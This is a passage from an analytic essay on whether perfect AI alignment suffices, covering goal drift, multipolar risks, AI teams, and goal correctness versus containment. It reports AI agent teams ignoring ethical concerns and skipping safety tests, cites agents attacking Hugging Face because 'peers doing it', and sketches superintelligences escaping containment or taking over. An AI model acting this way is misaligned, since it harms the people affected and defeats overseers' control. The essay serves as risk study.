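A goal can also remain clear and become out of date. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat takeover by a friendly AI as a danger that can materialise late. They split the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power into four parts. AI that does all economically valuable work better than people arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the outset with probability p₃. If it starts out aligned, it is unable to correct its goals later with probability p₄. This gives

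p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The second term is the risk from the friendly AI, and it can be large. If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, misalignment from the outset contributes 12.5 percentage points and the friendly AI another 6.25. In another of their scenarios, advanced AI is certain to arrive and has a 30 per cent chance of taking over, a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned and a 50 per cent chance of being unable to correct itself. The friendly AI then contributes 10.5 points and the misaligned one 9. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that even if the first attempt at alignment will probably succeed, the greater risk could still come from a friendly AI that later goes wrong.

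Growiec and Prettner give two reasons why a friendly AI might not stay friendly. Its goals may shift in meaning when it improves itself or builds a successor. People may also learn that the original idea of a good future was mistaken, as they have repeatedly before. Rapid growth might change the climate, a new industry might emit a pollutant whose effects appear only decades later, or people might suffer from no longer deciding anything.

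The pollutant is a weak example. A system that cares about people and learns that a chemical is poisoning them will stop making it without needing a new goal. It would refuse only if its goal left out people's health or measured health by a proxy that the chemical doesn't affect. In either case the system was misaligned from the start, so part of what Growiec and Prettner count as late failure is early failure that shows up late. Their point about people's changing ideas is stronger. Like the ancient Greeks in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example, today's builders might sincerely hold values that their grandchildren come to reject, and the system would go on serving the builders' values.

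Having the machine keep learning what people value may not be enough. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that a system needs some values in order to do anything, including learn, so the usual resistance to changing them would be there from the start. If the system learns while it operates, its current values also affect what it learns. For example, it might ask people only questions whose answers would leave its values unchanged.

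Spizzirri (2026) argues more generally in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values, whether a value function, a list of principles or a set of learned preferences, is enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. He argues that the trouble begins when the statement stops responding to the world that the system is changing. Suppose developers teach an AI to value transparency, by which they mean explaining its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. "Transparency" now has two meanings that the developers never had to separate. The meaning of "consent" might split in the same way if an assistant cultivates users' trust to make its work easier, and they then agree to things they would once have refused.

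Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no value function can represent human values completely, so perfect alignment in the strict sense has no target. A system could instead keep a list of options, none of which is better than another in every respect. Spizzirri replies that it must still choose one of them when it acts. But someone who chooses between two good careers has not betrayed any values, so having to choose seems a less serious problem than he suggests, at least if the choice can be revisited.

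He claims to show only that the known remedies undermine one another, not that a fixed statement must fail. He also thinks fixed statements are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor. The best reply to him is to aim the machine at what people would value on reflection, because the answers could then change while the goal stayed the same. But the machine would influence the people it consulted. If it followed whatever they came to want, it could succeed by making them want something easy. To rule that out, the goal has to distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation, and the example of consent suggests that this distinction may need revising as machines find new ways to influence people.

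### Honest mistakes

A system with exactly the right values can still do something terrible by accident. A commenter on the post *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that every unintended engineering disaster reveals a factor missing from the designers' model. After two Boeing Max airliners crashed, the manufacturer and its regulator had strong reasons to be careful, yet a door came off another Max in flight. On this view, people become competent partly by learning from failures which details matter. A superintelligence reshaping the world would be doing many things for the first time, with no earlier failures to learn from. An early mistake could be large enough to kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it.

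A system more skilled than people can still make more mistakes than they do if it makes many more decisions. If its error rate per decision is a tenth of theirs but it makes a thousand times as many decisions, it will make a hundred times as many mistakes.

Another commenter replies that small errors don't have to build up into large ones. People run very complicated systems with low failure rates by staying well within what they can handle and by building in backups. A superintelligence should be better at this than people. It could test a new industry on one island before spreading it to the rest of the world. With no rival to hurry it, a system that cared about people would have good reason to accept the delay.

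The dangers people would face without the system also matter. An asteroid or an engineered plague could surprise humanity whether or not it had built a superintelligence, and it would be better off facing them with help. This reply doesn't cover hazards that exist only because the system created them. Even then, an honest mistake doesn't change the system's goal, so the system will try to undo the damage. Yudkowsky's 2001 standard of no nonrecoverable errors allows for such mistakes. The argument from failure is strongest for the first attempt at anything that can't be tested on a small scale.

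### Machines that evolve

A more radical objection is that self-sustaining machines will drift towards making the Earth unliveable for people, whatever goals they start with. Such machines would mine their own materials, generate their own power and build their own replacements. Supporters of this view call it *Substrate Needs Convergence*, where "substrate" means the physical material the machines are made of. They think such a system cannot, even in principle, be made compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is never to build it.

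The proposed mechanism is natural selection among the system's parts. Suppose a million cooling units each order their own spares, and a fault in one makes it order slightly too many. The extra spares make copies of that unit more common, even though nobody planned this and it is not the goal of any part of the system. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with the usual worry about instrumental goals. Those goals arise from planning inside the system, whereas selection pressures come from outside and depend on which components last and spread. Machines and living things thrive in different conditions. Damp, oxygen-rich air suits people but rusts steel, so over many generations selection would favour machines that made the environment better for machines.

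A perfectly aligned system would try to stop this, so the argument also depends on the premise that holding back these pressures takes more control than any system could ever have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* takes no position on whether the argument is correct and leaves the proof of that premise to others. Several people in the discussion agree that the whole argument depends on it.

The dispute can be written as a comparison of growth rates. Suppose that as a system's capability x increases, its power to control its parts grows as xᵃ and the amount that needs controlling grows as xᵇ. If a is 2 and b is 3, a system with capability 10 has 100 units of control and needs 1,000. If a is 3 and b is 2, it has 1,000 units and needs only 100. Neither side has measured a or b, but supporters expect b to be larger because each new component can interact with all the others. Critics expect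 a to be larger because a system can use its intelligence to build safeguards.

Some evidence supports the critics. Selection needs variations that pass from one copy to the next, and computers can compare each copy with a stored original and discard the ones that differ. A supporter of the argument concedes that error correction works very well for individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software isn't constantly changing. He thinks a superintelligence is different because it keeps learning, so it can't compare its latest version with a fixed original. If he is right, the argument applies much more to the parts of the system that learn than to the factories that copy a fixed design. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* goes further and claims that any barrier between the machines and the living world would have to be perfect forever, because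 even a momentary gap would let self-copying machines through. This assumes that the copies would spread faster than the system could respond, which may be true of some machines but hardly of all.

Another reply is that an aligned system would foresee the problem. If people can work out that a superintelligence would drift, so can the superintelligence. One commenter compares it to a villager who, after a werewolf bites him, learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone he loves. He would kill himself first and, if he could, stop other werewolves from biting anyone. Similarly, the system might help people for twenty years and then shut itself down, or refuse to automate the last few jobs that would make it self-sufficient.

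This seems a good reply if the system can predict the drift while its values are still sound. The villager knows when the full moon will come, but drift may come without warning. *Value drift threat models* describes an AI that cares about many things, only one of which is people, and that builds a successor, which builds another. At each step, the world rewards skill at making tools and gathering power, but nothing outside the AI rewards caring about people, so that care may disappear. The AI might notice the change and stop. It might instead see the change as moral progress, as people now see the abolition of slavery, or be like an addict who can see what is happening but can't quit. This AI starts in a worse position than a perfectly aligned one, which would have no goals competing with its care for people. But even a perfectly aligned system would need some way to distinguish moral progress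 from decay.

### How small risks add up

Most of these disputes depend on how the risk changes from one revision to the next. If every revision has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 revisions is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If instead the first revision has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, but the risk halves with each revision because the system gets better at checking itself, the risks never add up to more than 2 per cent. The goal then has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever, however many revisions the system makes.

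Even if the risk of losing the goal falls with each revision, it may fall too slowly to protect the goal forever. If the risk is 1 per cent at the first revision, half of 1 per cent at the second, a third of 1 per cent at the third, and so on, the goal will eventually be lost, though this may take so long that it hardly matters.

| Risk of corruption at each revision | Goal intact after 1,000 revisions | After a million | For ever |
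|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1%, halving each time | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the revision | 93% | 87% | 0% |

Growiec and Prettner make the same point about a small, constant risk of extinction from causes other than AI. If the risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, extinction is eventually certain and takes 1,000 years on average.

A system could reduce the risk at each revision by keeping three copies of its goal and going with the majority. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of corruption per revision and the faults are independent, two copies will fail together about three times in a million revisions, and the goal has a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 of them. If one fault in ten affects all three copies at once, the chance of survival falls to about 90 per cent. Faults from damaged memory chips are likely to be independent,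 but a mistaken idea about what people value would probably affect every copy.

People who expect drift think new capabilities keep bringing new risks, so the risk at each revision never falls very far. Their opponents expect the system to get better at checking itself faster than the risks grow. Someone who thinks the first two patterns in the table are equally likely should give the goal a 67 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 revisions and a 49 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If they then learned that a system's goal had survived 1,000 revisions, they should raise the probability of the halving pattern from 50 to about 73 per cent. But, as with the smile-maximiser, the system's own checks could not establish that the goal had survived, so somebody would need another way to find out.

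## Would one perfectly aligned system remove the risks that come from other people and other AIs?

Even if its goal survives every revision, the system has to share the world with people and any other AIs they build. Premise 4 was that it can prevent or manage the dangers these create. Suppose one company finishes a perfectly aligned superintelligence in March, and a careless competitor expects to finish another in June. The first system will protect people from the second only if it can stop the second, which depends on its lead, and if its goal calls for doing so, which depends on whom it is aligned with.

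| | A lead large enough to make it a singleton | Rivals of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with one owner | The owner decides what happens to everyone else | Owners compete, and each system takes its owner's side |
| Aligned with everyone | The system deals with dangers from elsewhere, as premise 4 claims | The system tries to protect people, but it may have to bargain or fight, and it can lose |

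Premise 4 is safe to assume only for a system that is aligned with everyone and has no serious rivals. Companies have more reason to build systems that do what their owners or customers want than what everyone wants, because that is what people pay for.

### When every owner has an obedient machine

AI systems could be dangerous in large numbers even if all of them always obeyed. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) expects the first human-level AIs to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. He also argues that a system that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that shares humanity's values, and that its owners can correct some mistakes as they go along.

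The first owners could then try to stop anyone else from building such a system, which people in the field call a pivotal act. Herd thinks this would be risky or bloody if AI improves fairly slowly. In that case, the system would have to hack and sabotage rival projects and then watch the world for new ones, because it could not release tiny robots to melt every other laboratory's chips. The owners might lose their nerve, and the attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war.

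If nobody prevents it, more and more people will get systems that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, one of them will tell their system to hide, build automated factories underground, make itself more intelligent and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players face only once, in which the first to attack probably wins. He fears that the winner will tend to be the worst of the players, because decent people are slower to risk mass destruction.

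An owner who would rather live in peace has reason to attack only if she thinks somebody else might, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma attacking is the better choice whatever the others do. Suppose she values lasting peace at 80, winning a war at 60 and losing one at 0. She gets 60 if she attacks first, and if she waits she gets 80 unless somebody else attacks. She should attack once the chance of that exceeds 25 per cent. If each rival independently has a 3 per cent chance of attacking, the combined chance is 24 per cent with nine rivals and 26 per cent with ten. Adding a tenth rival therefore gives her reason to attack, even though she has no more reason than before to fear any of the others. Herd notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far with only nine participants. He thinks people could also survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely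 unless somebody finds new ways to cooperate.

One commenter objects that Herd's position is inconsistent. If the first attacker wins and stays in control, the attack was a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts aren't as hard as Herd claims. If they are too hard, the attacker can't stop somebody else from building a new system and displacing him. Herd replies that a pivotal act can be difficult and still succeed, and that good people may put it off until only a much bloodier one would work. This answers the objection but changes his prediction, because both sides now expect a single winner and disagree about who it will be.

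In a later edit, Herd also changed his mind about the timing. He wrote that the first groups to control such systems will probably act before the systems spread, even if doing so is risky, because the danger seems so obvious. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. They could then use their obedient system to work out how to build one that shares humanity's values, and hand control to it before somebody vicious takes over. This brings him close to the older tradition, with an obedient system as the route to a perfectly aligned one.

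Herd knows of good arguments that this scenario isn't inevitable. It depends on what the decisive weapons are like. Eli Tyre, whose similar analysis Herd cites, thinks a pivotal act is necessary if those weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can develop and use them cheaply or quietly. A commenter on Herd's post finds a peaceful loss of control more plausible than a war between owners. People would hand over more decisions to AIs as the AIs became able to make them, and the AIs' economic influence would grow until people were no longer in control.

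### Power that anyone could use

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whether people or runaway machines use it. Deep knowledge of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have developed the electronics without the knowledge behind the weapons. A superintelligence would make such discoveries much faster. One of them might be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone.

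A few people would want to use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, the police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

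A perfectly aligned system would refuse to help a cult that wanted to harm people, but that protects people only if the cult can't find another system that will help. Nielsen expects armies, open-source developers and people who believe in unrestricted inquiry to want systems without the same limits. He also thinks such systems are easier to build, because "understand reality" is a clear target, while what counts as "behave acceptably" keeps changing.

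He even thinks that much alignment work makes things worse. Training language models on human ratings made ChatGPT politer and so a better product, and its success helped start an AI race. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs some but will eventually swim more slowly if she trains for nothing else.

He thinks the best reply to his argument is that people have usually managed new dangers as they appeared, and next time they will have superintelligences to help. He accepts this for the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up with a sudden jump in technology over a longer period, and nothing guarantees that defence will be as easy as attack. He admits that his case rests partly on toy models and heuristic arguments, and that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin.

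How much an aligned system could do about such a recipe depends on its lead. If it found the dangerous virus a year before anyone else, it might use that time to prepare a vaccine. If the recipe were for a bomb that anyone could build in a garage, it would have to monitor what people were building. Nielsen allows for this when he writes that other people will build superintelligences too unless one organisation with an aligned system "rises to totalitarian dominance". He would rather strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies, though he says he does not know how to make this succeed.

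### Großmann's three claims

Harm might occur even if nobody intends it. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann argues that alignment lacks a clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that it would not be enough to make society safe.

On how to define alignment, Großmann repeats the familiar point that people's values conflict and change, and he warns against judging alignment in hindsight. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. This would have been helpful by the standards of the time. If transformers later led to a disaster, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to call that AI misaligned. Großmann would judge it by what people intended and could have known at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. By that standard, an aligned system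 can do serious harm, so calling a system aligned no longer means that it is safe.

His case against guarantees draws on several mathematical results. No general procedure can check every possible program for a property like alignment, and for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. He grants that these are worst-case results and that people can meet narrow targets under restricted conditions. Similarly, programmers can prove that many particular programs will stop running, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. The results rule out a universal test for alignment, but not a system designed to be easy to check. Any proof about such a system would still depend on an accurate model of the world it acts in.

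If Großmann is right so far, people may never build a perfectly aligned system. His third claim bears more directly on premise 4 because it supposes that they have built one. One reason he gives is that systems change their surroundings. For example, two districts might have the same amount of crime, and a program might send police to whichever has more recorded crime. If the police happen to record one extra burglary in the first district, the program sends them back there, they record more crimes, and the program sends still more police. Großmann cites work showing that such a loop can keep escalating even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

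Small amounts of help can also push people across a threshold. Hackers might abandon an attack because they don't understand the target's software. If an assistant explains the design, interprets some logs and adapts some code, each answer looks harmless, but together they make the attack possible. Public bodies have similar thresholds. They can cope with objections to a planning application partly because objections take time to write, and a thousand well-behaved assistants could write more than officials can handle.

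Großmann argues from these cases but does not prove that alignment must fail, and by "aligned" he means something weaker than strictly perfect alignment. A system that ranked every outcome correctly would account for how its patrols affect its own records and for the chance that it was talking to hackers. It might still misjudge them, but the mistake would not come from a fault in its goal. His examples count more against systems aligned with one user's intentions or with a fixed list of permitted actions.

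### Why aligned parts can make an unsafe whole

Several superintelligences, each perfectly aligned with its own owner, can still leave every owner worse off. Suppose ten firms fish the same lake, and each has a superintelligence that does exactly what the firm wants. An extra boat earns the firm that adds it £100 a day but costs the ten firms £300 in lost fish, shared equally. That firm bears only £30 of the loss, so every system recommends another boat. If all ten firms follow the advice, each earns £100 and loses £300. A single system aligned with all ten would count the full £300 and recommend against every boat. So would ten systems that each gave equal weight to all the firms.

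Even systems with identical goals can fail to coordinate, like the agent that pressed the red button because it expected its other self to press it. Two superintelligences with the same correct value function would have no reason to deceive each other, and they could usually talk. If everyone's goals were perfectly aligned, there would be no conflicts of interest, but there could still be misunderstandings.

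Present AI systems offer some evidence on how groups behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model, on ten consulting jobs and two programming tasks in which business success conflicted with ethical behavior. One job was to raise a bank's profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating against borrowers. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better for the business and worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing their source gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

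The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work into small pieces, and an agent asked only for a cost forecast didn't consider who might get hurt. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then left them out of later emails. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting jobs but didn't shrink at all on one programming task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

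In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents, one manager and eight programmers, write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. They asked the team to catch 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 per cent of them means treating at least 27, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The results for five Anthropic models suggest that a more capable model does not reliably make a safer team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. But on a task about recommending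 news, the gap between team and single agent was only 3 points with Mythos Preview, the smallest of the five.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders in an emergency to leave it to others to act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix problems they noticed. These differences accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but on the news task they explained part of the gap for only one model. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for overall safety, with the power to change any agent's work. This brought most teams close to the single agent's record. The arrangement resembles premise 4 on a small scale, because one well-meaning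 agent oversees the work and can overrule the rest.

Other experiments find that groups can drift without any division of labour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that favour one side of an issue when they start evenly split can end up on the other side if enough of them start there. This happens with some models and issues but not others. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that a group's decisions can change greatly when only the order in which its members take part is changed. Großmann also quotes METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its brief but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

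None of these experiments began with perfectly aligned agents, as Großmann himself points out. An agent that truly cared about the patients would have tested the software whether or not this was its job, but one that only wanted to do what its manager asked might not have. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible. So the experiments show that good behaviour in single agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group, but they provide little evidence about groups of agents with perfect values. The research is also limited. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on whether safe individuals make a safe group.

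A group's structure can also reduce risk. A bank has one clerk request a payment and another approve it, so that it doesn't have to rely on every clerk being honest. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) claims that unreliable AI systems can likewise form a reliable group, for instance by limiting what each one sees. If so, a safe society of AIs might not need perfect members.

### Those who have no say

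A system aligned with everyone's present preferences would also carry out their moral mistakes. One built by the ancient Greeks, for example, might have preserved slavery. Moral progress has often started with a minority that most people thought was wrong. If a system carries out the majority's wishes everywhere and permanently, such a minority may never get the chance to persuade anyone.

Animals count in such a system only as far as people care about them. It would count people's wish for cheap eggs but give no direct weight to the hens' own interests, so a superintelligence might make factory farms far more efficient. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, but many people would rather leave nature alone. If people took living ecosystems to other planets, they could unintentionally multiply that suffering.

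Digital minds are a harder case. These would be programs that can suffer or enjoy things, such as detailed simulations of human brains, and there could be enormous numbers of them. Nobody knows how to recognise one. A language model can write movingly about pain whether or not it feels any, because it learned from what people wrote, and it shares no evolutionary history with people that would help settle the question. Ignoring real suffering would be terrible, but giving rights to programs that feel nothing might make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. Owners at war might even threaten to create suffering minds to win concessions, and an obedient system would carry out the threat.

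### What a system with considered values could do

A defender of premise 4 can reply that a superintelligence is good at solving problems like these. Suppose the first system has the values people would hold after long reflection, and a lead of several years. It can find careless AI projects early, offer their owners a share of the benefits, and block them if they refuse. It can search for recipes for ruin before any cult does, and prepare defences or keep the materials out of reach. Since it cares about the whole lake, it won't recommend the extra boat. It can organise its own internal teams so that somebody is always responsible for the result.

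A perfectly aligned system would also know that present opinion may be wrong, so it could postpone irreversible steps, such as settling other planets, while people debated them. It could study which programs have experiences and, in the meantime, treat gently any that might.

This is a good reply to Nielsen and Herd, who both describe worlds in which no such system is in charge. It also answers much of Großmann's third claim, though not his doubts about whether anyone could build such a system. But the reply depends on what people would value after reflection. If they thought about wild animals for a thousand years and still didn't care about their suffering, a perfectly aligned system wouldn't either. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters whatever people conclude would call the result a catastrophe, even though the system had made no mistake by its own standard.

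For one system to remove these risks, people would have to trust it with enough power to overrule every government. They would be relying on tests that a smile-maximiser could pass, and if they were wrong they could not take the power back. One commenter on Herd's post therefore prefers obedient systems, perhaps under a United Nations commission, because people could change the systems' instructions when unforeseen side effects appeared.

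The same commenter raises a difficulty that remains even if the system's values are right. An aligned superintelligence would at least have to stop other people from building unaligned ones. If most people support this, there is little conflict. If they don't, a system with a conscience might refuse to fight them, and then it couldn't protect them. Or it might fight them, and they would no longer consider it good. A defender could answer that people would want the protection on reflection, as a drunk driver might later be glad that a friend took the keys. But someone could defend a tyrant's machine the same way, and the people it overruled would have no independent way to tell it from an aligned one.

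A singleton that enforced only a few rules, such as a ban on unsafe superintelligence, would leave most decisions to people, so small errors in its view of the good life would be less dangerous. But to enforce even that ban, it would need to be able to inspect any laboratory or data centre in the world and defeat any army that tried to keep it out.

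## How do the odds of getting the goal right compare with the odds of containing the system?

The smile-maximiser described earlier could pass every test, so people may not want to rely entirely on a system's goal. They could instead rely on containment, which means limiting what the system can do. Both approaches look hard, for reasons that seem opposite. Getting the goal right is conjunctive, meaning that every part of it has to be right. Containment fails if there is a single gap, so its failure is disjunctive.

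In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that if people are to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), many things must go right, only some of which concern the goal itself. A leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Its researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Soares expects ruin if any of these is missing, and he thinks ruin is more than 90 per cent likely within our lifetimes.

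The second half draws on the researcher Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). Sotala complains that most discussions tell a single story, in which one group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics can fairly reply that such a detailed story is unlikely. Sotala answers that catastrophe could happen in several different ways, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. For instance, the owners might lift the limits on the system themselves because doing so is profitable or because they trust it. He too is writing about catastrophe in general, not only containment.

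### The same structure on both sides

The contrast is between the success of one approach and the failure of the other. Suppose a goal has ten parts and a container has ten seals. The goal is right if all ten parts are right, and the container works if all ten seals hold. A single wrong part is enough to make the goal wrong, just as a single leak is enough to make the container fail. This is an instance of De Morgan's laws, by which "not all of these hold" means the same as "at least one of these fails".

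If any one of several events could cause disaster, safety requires preventing all of them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five types. Four are defined by who intends the killing (a state, an institution, an individual or an AI), and the fifth covers deaths that nobody intends. Critch and Tsimerman call it "tautological" that people have to prevent all five to survive.

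If a goal has ten independent parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole goal has a 60 per cent chance. Ten independent seals that are each 95 per cent reliable also have a 60 per cent chance of all holding. At 99 per cent each, both figures rise to 90. We learn little from the number of parts alone, since anybody can divide the same goal into three parts or three hundred. Someone replying to Soares on a forum makes this point and argues that some of his conditions are nearly certain. One condition is that people work on alignment as a central part of building AI, which the commenter says has basically happened already.

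The estimate can depend on whether someone lists the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Soares with Carlsmith, who in other work modelled catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions. Someone who gave each of six such conditions an even chance, given the ones before it, would put catastrophe at under 2 per cent. Someone who did the same with six conditions for survival would put survival at under 2 per cent, and the two estimates can't both be right. The page adds that real disasters can mix the two forms, for instance by happening if A and B both hold or if C does.

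### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy is splitting an event into many stages, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying these into a tiny number without considering how the stages depend on one another. Soares imagines a reader accusing him of a version of it. He agrees that his conditions are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He says his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists.

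Correlation between the conditions can make a large difference to the odds of meeting them all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent, and that it has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of ten conditions if it is competent and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. The chance of meeting all ten is then about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the competent case. Each condition taken alone has a 54.5 per cent chance of being met, so someone who treated the conditions as independent and multiplied the ten chances together would get 0.2 per cent.

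Soares doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks competence is unlikely. He cites the American government's response to COVID, which he says included banning private testing, and he doubts that a warning from AI would have a better effect. The COVID example applies to containment at least as much as to the choice of goal, since containment depends on institutions that keep enforcing the limits.

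A commenter on the post objects that Soares left out the premise that an early AI with the wrong goal would defeat people, which the commenter thinks is quite unlikely. Another replies that human intelligence is easy to surpass. People never evolved to do science, most can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about three days of playing against itself. But the replier admits that the Go result doesn't prove the same would happen in work that depends on physical data. A system can also plan far better than people and still lack the means to carry out its plans, which is the situation containment tries to create.

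### How long each has to hold

According to the older argument, people have to get the goal right only once, and the system then preserves it. Containment has to hold every day the system runs. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, it has a 96 per cent chance of lasting one year, 69 per cent of lasting ten and 33 per cent of lasting thirty. Containment would then be more reliable than the ten-part goal for about the first fourteen years and less reliable after that.

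| | Chance of success | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-part goal, each part 95% likely to be right | 60%, once | Better methods for every part, or a goal that tolerates an error |
| Containment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day | 96% for one year, 69% for ten, 33% for thirty | A lower daily risk, or switching the system off sooner |

This comparison assumes that the goal is permanent. If the goal can drift as the system revises itself, getting it right once has less advantage over containment, or none.

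It also assumes that the daily risk to containment stays the same. The risk might rise as the system becomes more capable, or fall as people find and repair weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) argues that confinement can at best delay the full outbreak of problems. But a delay could be enough. If a contained system helps researchers for a year and they use what they learn to specify a safer goal, containment has to last only that year. Living alongside a contained superintelligence for centuries would require containment that is much closer to perfect.

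### An opponent that looks for the gap

The daily figure is an average based on failures happening by chance, so it is misleading if a system that wants to get out looks for the weakest point. Suppose a building has 100 doors and each has a 1 per cent chance of being unlocked. Someone who tries one door at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting in, but trying every door raises that to 63 per cent. A superintelligence might also find doors that the builders didn't know about, which this calculation leaves out.

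Nobody searches for errors in a goal in quite this way, because no one is trying to hide them. But a powerful system looks for whatever its value function rates highest, which may lead it to cases where the function is wrong.

A system that repeatedly tries to defeat its safeguards can also reveal itself, and after a failed attempt people can strengthen those safeguards or switch it off. The usual answer is that a superintelligence would wait until it was sure to succeed. Sotala doubts this when several AIs exist, because a system might act while its chances are still slim if waiting would give a rival time to act first. Such attempts could cause terrible damage, but people might contain some of these systems and learn from them before they face a stronger one. This matters less if the first system to make an attempt is already too powerful to stop, as on the first critical try.

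### Safeguards that share their failures

Safeguards can back one another up. Suppose there are three, each fails 10 per cent of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, all three fail 10 per cent of the time, and the second and third add nothing. As with the three copies of a goal described earlier, even a rare shared fault removes much of the benefit. A 1 per cent chance of an event that defeats all three raises the chance that they all fail from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent.

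The parts of a goal usually can't stand in for one another in this way. If a system doesn't mind suffering, having the right view of freedom won't make it avoid suffering. But success on the different parts may still be correlated, since a system might learn all of them by the same process. If that process works for either every part or none, and works 95 per cent of the time, the ten-part goal has a 95 per cent chance of being right, rather than the 60 per cent it would have if the parts were independent. Correlation improves the odds when everything must succeed, but worsens them when one success out of several is enough.

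The odds also depend on whether a single mistake in the goal would ruin the future. If the goal has ten independent parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 60 per cent, and the chance that no more than one is wrong is 91 per cent. Someone who thinks one wrong part would ruin the future should use the 60 per cent figure, and someone who thinks it would only make the future somewhat worse should use 91. In this example, that disagreement matters more than raising each part's reliability from 95 to 98 per cent, which would bring the chance of a fully correct goal to 82 per cent.

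In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far existing alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times, so together they are more reliable than a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time. If the ten always failed together, they would fail 10 per cent of the time, and the single technique would be more reliable. Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make alignment techniques fail, and judged which of seven techniques each condition threatens. The table gives their judgements on four of the conditions.

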